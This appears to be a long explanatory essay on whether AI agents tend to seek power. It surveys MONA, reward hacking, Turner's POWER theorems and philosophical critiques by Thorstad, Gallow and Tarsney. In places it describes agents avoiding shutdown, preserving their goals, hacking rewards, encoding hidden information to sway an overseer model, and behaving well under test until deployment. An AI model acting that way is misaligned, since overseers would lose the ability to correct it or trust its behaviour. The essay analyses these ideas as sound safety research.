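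Good approval is hard to produce. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple learned ones. In the best run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps instead of about a million. Heath also notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack.

Trying to improve approval by basing it on real or simulated results can bring the hacks back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made from the summary. The system again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this influenced the other model's decision.

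### When the agent is unsure of the date

A deadline may have little effect if the agent isn't certain when it falls. The agent whose resources grow by 10% per step should produce from the start if it knows that it has ten steps. But if it thinks there is a 1% chance that it has 100 steps instead, producing throughout has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.9 units. Gathering for 89 steps and then producing will probably yield nothing, but it has a 1% chance of yielding about 53,000 units. Its expected value is therefore about 531 units, so the agent should gather from the start.

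It should also continue after step 10, when the deadline has almost certainly passed. The agent's choices matter to it only if it still has time left, so it acts as though it does.

Bounded utility or a limit on growth would reduce this effect by capping how much the unlikely case could be worth. Designers can also choose a deadline that is easy to check. An agent can be much surer that an episode has reached its fiftieth step than that the year is 2100. But if the utility function defines the deadline by the reading on a clock, the agent could extend the deadline by stopping the clock, much as Omohundro's chess robot could raise its score by changing a register.

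### Goals that reach beyond the episode

BoMAI calculates which actions will bring the most reward in the current episode. A trained neural network may not work this way, because training adjusts the network until its behaviour earns a high reward, and more than one goal could lead to that behaviour.

Suppose developers train a system in one-hour episodes and reward it for the paperclips it makes in that hour. It might end up with the goal of making paperclips during the episode, or of making as many as possible no matter when. If both goals lead to the same actions during training, the rewards don't favor either one. Once in use, a system with the second goal would have a reason to preserve itself and gather resources for years.

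Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that trained systems may well learn goals that apply over longer periods and larger scales than their training covered. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls these "beyond-episode goals". He also warns that training may in practice reward results over a longer period than what developers call an episode.

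Developers could respond by including situations where the two goals conflict. For example, they could let the system spend 10 minutes of the hour building a machine that would be useful only the next day. A system that cares about all paperclips might build it and would then earn less reward than one that cares only about the present hour, so training would discourage the longer-term goal.

This kind of training might stop working once the system understands that it is in training. If the system expects that building the machine would lead training to change its goal, it may serve its long-term goal better by concentrating on the present hour and waiting. Carlsmith considers such training more promising before a system has that understanding. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the system will behave. Experiments are needed to find out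 how often real systems act on such long-term goals.

### Regulating long-term planning

If nobody can reliably make long-term planners safe, governments could stop developers from building those above a certain level of capability. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes such a ban, along with strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents and mandatory reporting.

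In the podcast with the Center for AI Policy, the host read out their definition of a long-term planning agent: an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen said that some of these agents could be very beneficial, but that nobody yet knows how to make them safely.

The case for acting before any harm occurs depends on the difficulty of testing. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real opportunity, and it might succeed. With a fake opportunity, a capable enough agent might recognise the test and behave well until it is deployed. Cohen argued that years of good results with less capable agents wouldn't show that the same method works on an agent that can recognise a test.

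No single time horizon separates the dangerous agents from the rest, because a month might be short for an agent that has to build factories and long for one that can copy itself in minutes. A network trained only on short episodes might also acquire a long-term goal, even if nobody designed it to plan that far ahead.

Cohen suggested identifying the most capable systems by their dangerous abilities and the computing power used to train them, while exempting systems that only imitate people. He accepted that this rule would also stop some harmless systems. Osogami (2025) agrees in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that long-term planners are particularly dangerous, but would base regulation on how far an agent operates autonomously instead of on training compute. Some agents may also keep learning while in use, which complicates rules about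 training.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would go further in some respects, banning artificial superintelligence and pausing the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The bill has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned systems by their abilities, such as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks, or being able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition doesn't include how far ahead a system plans, so it could cover a very capable system that, like BoMAI, pursues reward only within the current episode.

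## What theorems about randomly chosen goals show at different discount rates

If we test convergence on one goal at a time, the answer depends partly on the goals we pick. Another method is to consider every goal an agent could have in a small, simple world and count how many favour each move. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to prove general results about which moves are best for most goals. The discount factor γ is a variable in the paper's model, so we can also see how the count changes as the agent's horizon grows.

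### A world with two rooms and an off switch

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent step-by-step choice, with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, and the action and the current state determine how likely each possible next state is. Every state has a reward, which the agent collects at each step it spends there, and the agent maximises its total discounted reward. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. The states and available actions stay fixed while the goals vary.

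The main example in Turner and colleagues has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can make one of three moves, and it can't undo any of them:

- It can shut down, which puts it in a state it can never leave.
- It can go left, through an entrance, into a room with an upper and a lower state. It can stay in the lower one as long as it likes, but it can spend only one step at a time in the upper one.
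- It can go right, through an entrance, into a room that is the same except that the agent can stay in either state.

The shutdown state has a reward like any other state, and the agent keeps collecting it at every step after shutting down. This reward represents how good the world is by the standards of the agent's goal while the agent is switched off. Shutting down is therefore optimal for some goals.

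The table shows how often each first move is best when we choose each state's reward independently and at random between 0 and 1.

| First move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 33.3% | 32.4% | 23.5% |
| Go left | 33.3% | 30.6% | 29.4% |
| Go right | 33.3% | 37.0% | 47.1% |

At γ = 0, only the next state matters. The shutdown state and the two entrances are equally likely to have the highest reward, so each move is best for a third of the goals. An agent this short-sighted has no tendency to avoid shutdown.

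As γ approaches 1, the entrances stop mattering because the agent spends only one step in them. Shutting down is best only if the shutdown state's reward beats every long-run alternative: staying in either state on the right, staying in the lower state on the left, or alternating between the two states on the left. The probability that shutting down is best is exactly 113/480, or about 0.235. This is between the 1/5 it would be with five states where the agent could stay permanently and the 1/4 it would be with four, because the agent can spend only half its time in the upper-left state.

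In the middle column, shutting down is best slightly more often than going left, even though the left room offers more choice. At γ = 0.5, the next step carries half of the total future weight, so an agent that goes left gets the average of the entrance's reward and the room's. An agent that shuts down gets a single reward throughout, and a single random number is very high more often than an average of two. Going left is best more often only if the extra choice lasts long enough to make up for the entrance. Thorstad describes the same example and ranks left above shutdown at every discount rate, but the theorems don't imply this, and the middle column is a counterexample.

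### POWER

Turner and colleagues also measure how useful it is to be in a given position. They define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The average is over randomly chosen goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. For example, if an agent gets a reward of 0.5 at every step, the formula gives 0.5 for every γ.

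With random rewards between 0 and 1, the three kinds of position in the example have these values:

| Position | γ close to 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Lower state on the left | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Lower state on the right | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Gap between right and left | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

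After shutdown, the agent gets the same reward forever, a random number between 0 and 1 that averages 1/2. On the right, it can settle in the better of two states, and the higher of two such numbers averages 2/3. On the left, an agent that looks only one step ahead also averages 2/3, because it can move to the better state at once. A more far-sighted agent averages less on the left, because half the time the better state is the upper one, where it can't stay. The average on the right is higher than the average on the left by γ/(6(1+γ)), which rises with γ.

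In worlds where the agent can always go back, a longer horizon makes differences in POWER smaller. On a three-by-three grid where the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, the centre gives it five choices for the next step and a corner gives it three. For γ close to 0, their POWER is 5/6 and 3/4. As γ approaches 1, both approach 9/10, since the agent can walk to the best of the nine squares and stay there. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. Small differences remain in a larger maze. A short-sighted agent has the most POWER at local junctions, and a far-sighted one has the most near the middle of the maze, where no square is very far away. Large differences at long horizons require moves that the agent can't reverse, such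 as shutting down.

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any goal. By this measure, people choosing lottery numbers have the power to win, because some choice would win. The paper therefore offers a variant based on the policies an agent would actually find. With that variant, an agent can gain power by learning more about its world as well as by moving to a better position.

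Moving to the position with the most POWER isn't always best. Turner and colleagues construct a case where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet for a far-sighted agent the second is best for two-thirds of goals. The first move leaves three places to settle, including the two available after the second, but it is a detour unless the third place is the best. In a forum post, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, uses education to explain the difference between having power and having a reason to seek it. College leads to either of two careers, and trade school leads to a third. If people can still go to trade school after college, then college keeps every career open, but it only delays someone whose best option is the trade.

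### Which results need a long horizon

The percentages in the first table depend on choosing every reward from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining "most goals" in terms of rearrangements. A rearrangement is one way of assigning a given list of rewards to the states. In their sense, most goals favour one move over another if, for every possible list of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the first move as favour the second.

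"Most" can therefore mean an exact tie. Suppose one of the eight states has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, which gives eight possible arrangements. For any γ between 0 and 1, going left is best in three of them, going right in three and shutting down in one. In the eighth, the reward is in the starting state, so all three moves are equally good.

We can show that right is at least as good as left for most goals by swapping rewards. If a goal favours left, swapping each left state's reward with that of its counterpart on the right produces a goal that favours right, because the agent can do everything in the right room that it could do in the left one. But a goal that favours right doesn't always favour left after the swap. Suppose the upper-right state has a reward of 1, the lower-left state has 0.8 and the others have 0. Right is better, because the agent can stay in the state worth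 1. After the swap, the 1 is in the upper-left state, which the agent can occupy only every other step, and the 0.8 is in the lower-right state. For a far-sighted agent, right is still better, averaging 0.8 per step against 0.5.

This result holds at every discount rate, even for very short-sighted agents, but it requires a strict symmetry. Every sequence of states that the agent could visit on the left must have a counterpart on the right with the same timing, and neither room can have another route into it. If reaching the right room took one step longer, the proof would no longer apply. Turner and colleagues accept that such symmetries are hard to find.

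Their other main theorem needs much less symmetry, but it applies only at γ = 1, where agents maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. At that rate, it matters only where the agent can end up, not how it gets there or how long it takes. The theorem implies that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the two sets don't overlap with the remaining options, most goals favour ending up in the larger set. For most goals, then, the agent will not settle in any given state if it could settle elsewhere. It may still pass through that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, so most goals favour avoiding it completely.

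In Pac-Man, for example, a player might face a choice between going left and being caught by a ghost, or going right and keeping thousands of endings available. If there were 1,000 such endings plus immediate death, and each had an independent random reward, death would be best for about 0.1% of goals. These randomly chosen goals need not resemble the game's usual scoring.

Real agents may have a γ close to 1 but not equal to it. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so a move that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to future work whether results about which moves are best also carry over from γ = 1 to nearby values.

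How close γ must be to 1 for an agent to avoid shutdown depends on how long it takes to reach something better. Suppose the shutdown state gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the best alternative gives 0.9 per step but takes longer to reach, with no reward on the way. At γ = 0.9, avoiding shutdown is worthwhile if the extra delay is at most 5 steps. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 58 steps, and at γ = 0.999 it is 587. An agent whose horizon is too short for the delay would accept shutdown, even though continuing would serve its goal better in the long run.

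None of these theorems is about gathering resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Their model doesn't include other agents, and they acknowledge that they have no formal account of when agents that seek POWER would take power from others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results about resources come from a different model. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity and, citing Gallow, that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

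### Agents that are trained and imperfect

Trained systems rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

The simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three outcomes: the ghost catches the player, the player gets a cherry, or the player gets an apple. There are six ways to assign scores of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An agent that goes for the highest score dies in two of them and survives in four. More generally, consider an agent's settings, such as these scores. If we can turn every setting that leads to death into n settings that lead to survival, without producing the same setting twice, then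 at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives more often than not, even though it ignores the scores. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always heads for the ghost, because changing its settings can't redirect it.

How retargetable a training method is depends partly on how capable it is. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an older training method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards the items carry. A method that can explore the next three rooms might stay in the first room for a key if keys are worth more than swords. Swapping the two rewards would then make it leave to find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that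 trained agents will therefore tend more strongly to seek power.

These tendencies also depend on the time available. In one result, Turner and Tadepalli consider which screens could appear after 1,000 steps. Far more are possible if the player leaves the first room, so most ways of rewarding the final screen favour leaving. If the game ended before the player could reach the door, the player would have no reason to try to leave.

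Training also rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only goals that fit what the agent did in training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behavior equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

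Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or go on to states that it never reached in training. Training gave no feedback on any of these states, so rearranging their rewards produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could visit repeatedly produces a goal that favours continuing. If n states can be swapped with shutdown in this way, at least n/(n+1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties.

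In this version the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once. Another state can therefore take the shutdown state's place only if the agent's future visits to it, discounted by γ, add up to more than one. Suppose the agent can stay in any of 500 unfamiliar states along a path, each one step further away than the last.

| Discount factor | States that can play the role | Goals that favour avoiding shutdown |
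|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 1 | At least 50% |
| γ = 0.9 | 22 | At least 96% |
| γ = 0.99 | 459 | At least 99.8% |

The steep rise depends partly on how the model represents shutdown. If the agent kept collecting the shutdown state's reward, as in the two-room example, the proof would fail for any state that takes more than one step to reach. The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. As Martin and colleagues found with AIXI, an agent that expects only negative rewards has a reason to end its run. The most doubtful assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits.

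### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a thought experiment to question what we can learn from counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large region that the agent can never leave. The agent can move between any two states there in one step, but it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that holds at every discount rate then implies that most goals favour going to Dreamland.

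If Dreamland's states have independent random rewards, entering it is a far-sighted agent's best move for about 76% of goals when it has 10 states and about 97% when it has 100. At γ = 0, only the first state counts, so Dreamland's size makes no difference and entering it is best for a third of goals.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorems have two options, each with a problem. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could make agents safe by telling them about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, but then they can't conclude that agents will avoid shutdown merely because it is a single state.

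Defenders should take the second option. The number of sheep the agent has counted doesn't affect paperclips or theorems, so a goal about either gives every state in Dreamland the same value. The best of 100 identical rewards is no better than any one of them, so the share of goals that favour Dreamland falls back to 23.5%. The first option also has a practical problem, because an agent that left for Dreamland at the first opportunity would do no work, and its developers would train it not to go.

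But the same test applies to the states outside Dreamland. A thousand endings in Pac-Man count separately only if goals distinguish between them. If most goals were only about whether the game was still running, there would be just two outcomes. We can conclude that agents will avoid shutdown only if we have a separate reason to think their goals are about things they could change by continuing to run. This is plausible for goals about the outside world, but it is close to the informal argument that Omohundro and Bostrom had already made. The theorems make that argument more precise but don't give it much independent support.

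### Whether an agent could easily have had a different goal

Rearranging rewards can also be misleading when the states really are different. Thorstad describes an agent in the two-room world that values shutdown at 3, both states in the left room at 2, both in the right room at 1, and the entrances and starting state at 0. If the agent is far-sighted, it shuts down, even though only about 19% of the ways to rearrange those eight numbers make shutdown the single best long-run outcome. The agent acts on the values it has, so that percentage would matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements.

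Thorstad compares this with someone who could either help an old woman across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but hardly changes how likely the person was to become a criminal. Similarly, if an AI system learned its values from reasonably good training, its acceptance of shutdown may not be a matter of luck, even if most rearrangements of those values would make it resist.

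Turner and colleagues accept part of this point. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards but may find it hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends random goals as a way to represent our ignorance, not how anyone builds agents. If we know nothing about an agent's goal, we have no reason to think it values one outcome more than another, so we should treat every rearrangement as equally likely. The count then gives us a starting estimate, which we should revise as we get evidence about the agent. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theorems less informative the more we know. If developers had trained a system to accept shutdown in thousands of varied situations, the results of that training would be much better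 evidence than the count.

Krakovna and Kramar offer a stronger reply, because they rearrange only the rewards of states that the agent never reached in training. Thorstad's passer-by grew up with plenty of feedback from society about robbery, but an AI system might get none about situations that arise only once it has capabilities it lacked in training. Its behaviour in training would then fit many goals for those situations, and designers couldn't tell which it had learned.

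Even so, a trained system probably values new situations like the familiar ones they resemble, rather than at random. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, but it was a simple one closely related to its training, and the agent kept running to the end of the level. Whether a system accepts shutdown in a new situation therefore depends on which familiar situations it treats as similar to shutdown. Counting rearrangements can't determine this, however close γ is to 1.

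Turner's view of the theorems has changed. In a 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner took them to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with ours. In May 2023 Turner added a note to an earlier post about the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do. In the model, the reward function is the agent's goal, but a trained network may end up with a different goal or no single goal.

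The note recommends the later work on retargetability as more realistic because that work doesn't require an optimal policy or assume that rewards become the agent's goal. But to apply it to a real system, we would need to know how changes in training affect what the system does when it can avoid shutdown, and how far ahead it plans when making that choice.

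## How much can be predicted without knowing the goal

Turner and colleagues' theorems apply to a small world of states and rewards. Several philosophers have asked more generally what we can predict about an agent's behavior if we know nothing about what it wants.

### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

Thorstad points out that arguments from convergence to disaster run together three claims:

- Some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
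- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
- They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Bostrom asserts that resources would help agents with many different goals, and infers that such agents are likely to seek them. A prediction of catastrophe also requires that agents will seize resources even when this seriously harms people. Suppose an agent expects to make 100 paperclips, and a power station would let it make 50 more. The agent will build the station if construction uses up materials for 20 paperclips, but not if it uses up materials for 60. Seizing every power station on Earth might add 10,000 paperclips, but an agent that counts the harm to people as equal to losing 50,000 won't do it.

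An agent may leave a useful means alone because of what it would have to give up. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to pursue it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources easily enough to make them worth the trouble. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about its desires. He is right about drawbacks such as conflict, which an agent may or may not mind. But using up time and energy is a drawback for almost any goal, and a more capable agent needs less of both to get the same resources.

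It is harder to show that an agent would cause a catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The usual argument is that developers will build misaligned agents, whose goals people would find undesirable. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that gives it no reason to take over the world. A catastrophe requires an agent that puts far too little weight on the harm of disempowering humanity, or one that values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm. If the paperclip agent counted the harm as equal to 5,000 paperclips, the extra 10,000 would outweigh it.

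Thorstad doubts that capable systems would go so badly wrong, partly because language models understand moral reasons. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not infect every living person with tumours to speed up its research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with that power, but the distinction between the three claims doesn't depend on GPT-4o's answer.

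Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more pessimistic about alignment, and convergence is only part of their argument. They expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation, but they also argue that these systems will form goals that conflict with ours and that existing alignment techniques have an uninspiring record.

### An agent with random desires

Gallow tests whether agents would actually pursue the means on Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that its desires are random. The model contains a finite number of possible histories of the world, and Sia's desires give each history a number. Gallow makes three assumptions about our uncertainty:

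- We expect every history to satisfy Sia equally well on average.
- A history is as likely to exceed that average by any given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much Sia likes one history tells us nothing about how much it likes another.

A history includes both Sia's actions and their results, so Sia may care about the means themselves. For example, it might want to calculate digits of pi and dislike taking a break to gather resources.

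For any two acts in a single choice, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. But when there are three or more acts, some may be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose the utilities Sia assigns to histories are drawn independently from the same bell curve. The spread of an act's expected utility is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the histories it could lead to.

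| Act | Relative spread | Chance that it is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Leads to one history for certain | 1 | 38% |
| Leads to either of two histories, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| Leads to any of four histories, equally likely | 0.5 | 29% |

An average of several random numbers is rarely extreme, so an act with uncertain results is less likely to be either the best or the worst. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less up to chance, and illustrates it with the same three percentages.

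No act can be the best more than half the time, because it beats any one rival only half the time. Gallow also proves that each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of being the best. That minimum is 25% with three acts, but only about one in 500,000 with twenty.

In a series of choices, Sia tends to keep its options open. Suppose each day offers a different prize, and Sia can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, the first is the best for 10% of possible desires, so there is a 90% chance that Sia waits. That chance is the same whether Sia commits to a whole plan at the start or decides again each day, although Gallow notes that in other cases the size of the bias towards keeping options open could differ between the two.

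The same reasoning gives Sia a bias towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either choose between *a* and *b* with its present desires, or first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gets it the better of two histories, while changing them gets it a third, in which it has *a* and different desires. If the values of all three histories are drawn from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. Both could be right, since Gallow's result is about what most desires would favour in a particular choice, not what rationality requires of every agent.

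Gallow doesn't think these biases are enough to predict catastrophe. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, so trying could leave more to chance. Cognitive enhancement has a similar drawback, because Sia can't foresee what a smarter version of itself would choose. A choice can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

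A preference for more choices also differs from a preference for staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. There are 11 plans, and only one takes the safe option immediately. If Sia is equally likely to choose any plan, it has a 91% chance of playing at least once, even though playing all ten rounds would leave it only a 16% chance of survival.

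This result depends on assigning separate random values to surviving without playing and surviving after one round. As with the states in Dreamland, a goal about paperclips wouldn't distinguish between histories with the same number of paperclips, so an agent with that goal would have no reason to play.

### A first step that the best plans share

A reader of Gallow's draft objected online that comparing whole plans misses the point of instrumental convergence. Even if any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the best plans may begin with the same step.

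Suppose an agent has three steps in which to turn a dial, and is equally likely to want it as far left or as far right as possible. Each move turns the dial by one unit, but the agent can use the first step to build a motor, after which each move turns it by two. Building the motor and then moving right twice leaves the dial 4 units to the right, while moving right three times without the motor leaves it 3 units to the right. An agent that wants the dial on the right prefers the first of these plans, and one that wants it on the left prefers the second, so each plan is preferred half the time. But whichever direction the agent wants, its best available plan begins with building the motor.

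The objection is therefore correct that a result about pairs of plans doesn't tell us how likely a first step is. Gallow's own prize example has the same feature, because most of the plans begin by waiting. In reply to the reader, he pointed to two opposing biases. Gaining new abilities early may open up more plans, but it may also make their results harder to predict. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the reader's more complicated version of the case.

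Neither bias explains why the motor is useful in the dial example. Only 4 of the 12 possible plans begin with the motor, and none of the plans leaves anything to chance. The motor is useful because the goal has a pattern. An agent that prefers the dial at 3 to the dial at 0 will like 4 even more. This inference doesn't hold in Gallow's model. If each of the 12 plans had its own random value, the best one would begin with the motor only a third of the time.

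Familiar goals, such as more paperclips or a cleaner room, have patterns, and Gallow's assumption describes them badly. But once we assume a pattern, we are no longer predicting from complete ignorance, and different patterns favour different first steps. An agent that wants the dial at exactly 3 should not build the motor, because it could then reach only 4, 0 or −4.

### Ranking positions by power

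In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about random goals. The agent moves through a decision tree with points where it chooses, points where chance determines the next step, and at least three possible final outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

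Utilities run from 0 to 1. Tarsney treats every rearrangement of the same utilities among the outcomes as equally likely. Tarsney also assumes that every range of utility functions has a positive probability and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. The values of different outcomes need not be independent.

Tarsney then defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two positions. A ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to. Four definitions of power reach different grades:

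| Position A gives more power than position B if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| Every lottery that B offers lies strictly inside the range that A offers | Absolute |
| A offers more than B after we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's range after we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

To see what the second definition requires, suppose position B gives each of three outcomes a probability of one-third. In position A, the agent can choose one outcome to have a probability of one-half, leaving the other two with one-quarter each. Whatever the agent wants, it does better in A, unless it values all three outcomes equally. If the outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, B is worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.625, so the agent would accept any risk of the worst outcome below 20% to get from B to A.

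The third definition is much weaker because it depends on how many options the agent has but not on which ones. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more options, but the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so the two moves are equally likely.

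Survival fits the first definition fairly well. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, surviving removes no options and usually adds some. Free information never removes an option either, because the agent can ignore it. Tarsney considers the case for all-purpose resources weaker, because the resources would have to help with every possible end. Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and neither of the first two definitions ranks such choices.

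Tarsney proves that no ranking of every pair of positions is even weakly convergent, so no better definition can fill all the gaps. His result can be illustrated with ten outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows what these positions are worth to two kinds of agent. The easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, and the hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and nine at 0.

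| Position | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out any one outcome | 1.000 | 0.111 |
| Make any one outcome three times as likely | 0.917 | 0.250 |
| Choose any outcome with 99% reliability | 0.999 | 0.990 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If we know nothing about which kind of agent we face, we can't say which of the first two positions it would probably choose.

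Near-absolute power, in the last row, largely removes this problem. It is worth almost the maximum to both agents, because someone who can bring about nearly any outcome rarely needs to choose between different kinds of power. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict behaviour better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Convergence might predict little in a world where many agents hold power and none could dominate.

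Even then, the goal matters if seeking power is risky. Suppose an attempt to get near-absolute power has a 20% chance of failing and leaving the agent with an outcome it values at 0. The attempt is worth 0.79 to the hard-to-please agent, far more than either alternative, so it should try. The attempt is worth 0.80 to the easy-to-please agent, but that agent can already guarantee itself 1 by ruling out the bad outcome, so it should not try.

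More power for one agent also doesn't have to mean less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking. They all have absolute power over the pizza at once. This changes when agents want different things and don't defer to each other, as might be true of people and a misaligned AI system.

Tarsney leaves open how much more likely a random agent is to choose power in most cases. He points out that the exact figure may not matter, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is reason enough to worry. This is a fair reply to Gallow's point that a bias toward an act need not make it likely, but only if the act would be dangerous and is that likely.

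### What it means to promote a goal

The argument for convergence often relies on the idea that gathering extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what "promotes" means in this claim.

If an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, it isn't clear what the action should be compared with. Suppose an applicant will get a job by writing to either the head of a department or the dean, and will write to the dean if not to the head. Writing to the head guarantees the job but doesn't make it more likely, because the applicant would otherwise get it by writing to the dean. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

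This makes the argument for dangerous convergence harder to complete. Gathering extreme amounts of resources instead of none promotes almost any goal, but few agents will face only those two options. Sharadin suggests we could prevent such a choice by giving every agent a basic income. Gathering extreme amounts instead of moderate ones would be dangerous in many more situations, but it doesn't promote every goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum right now is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. Someone who wants to be middle-class could fail by getting too much money.

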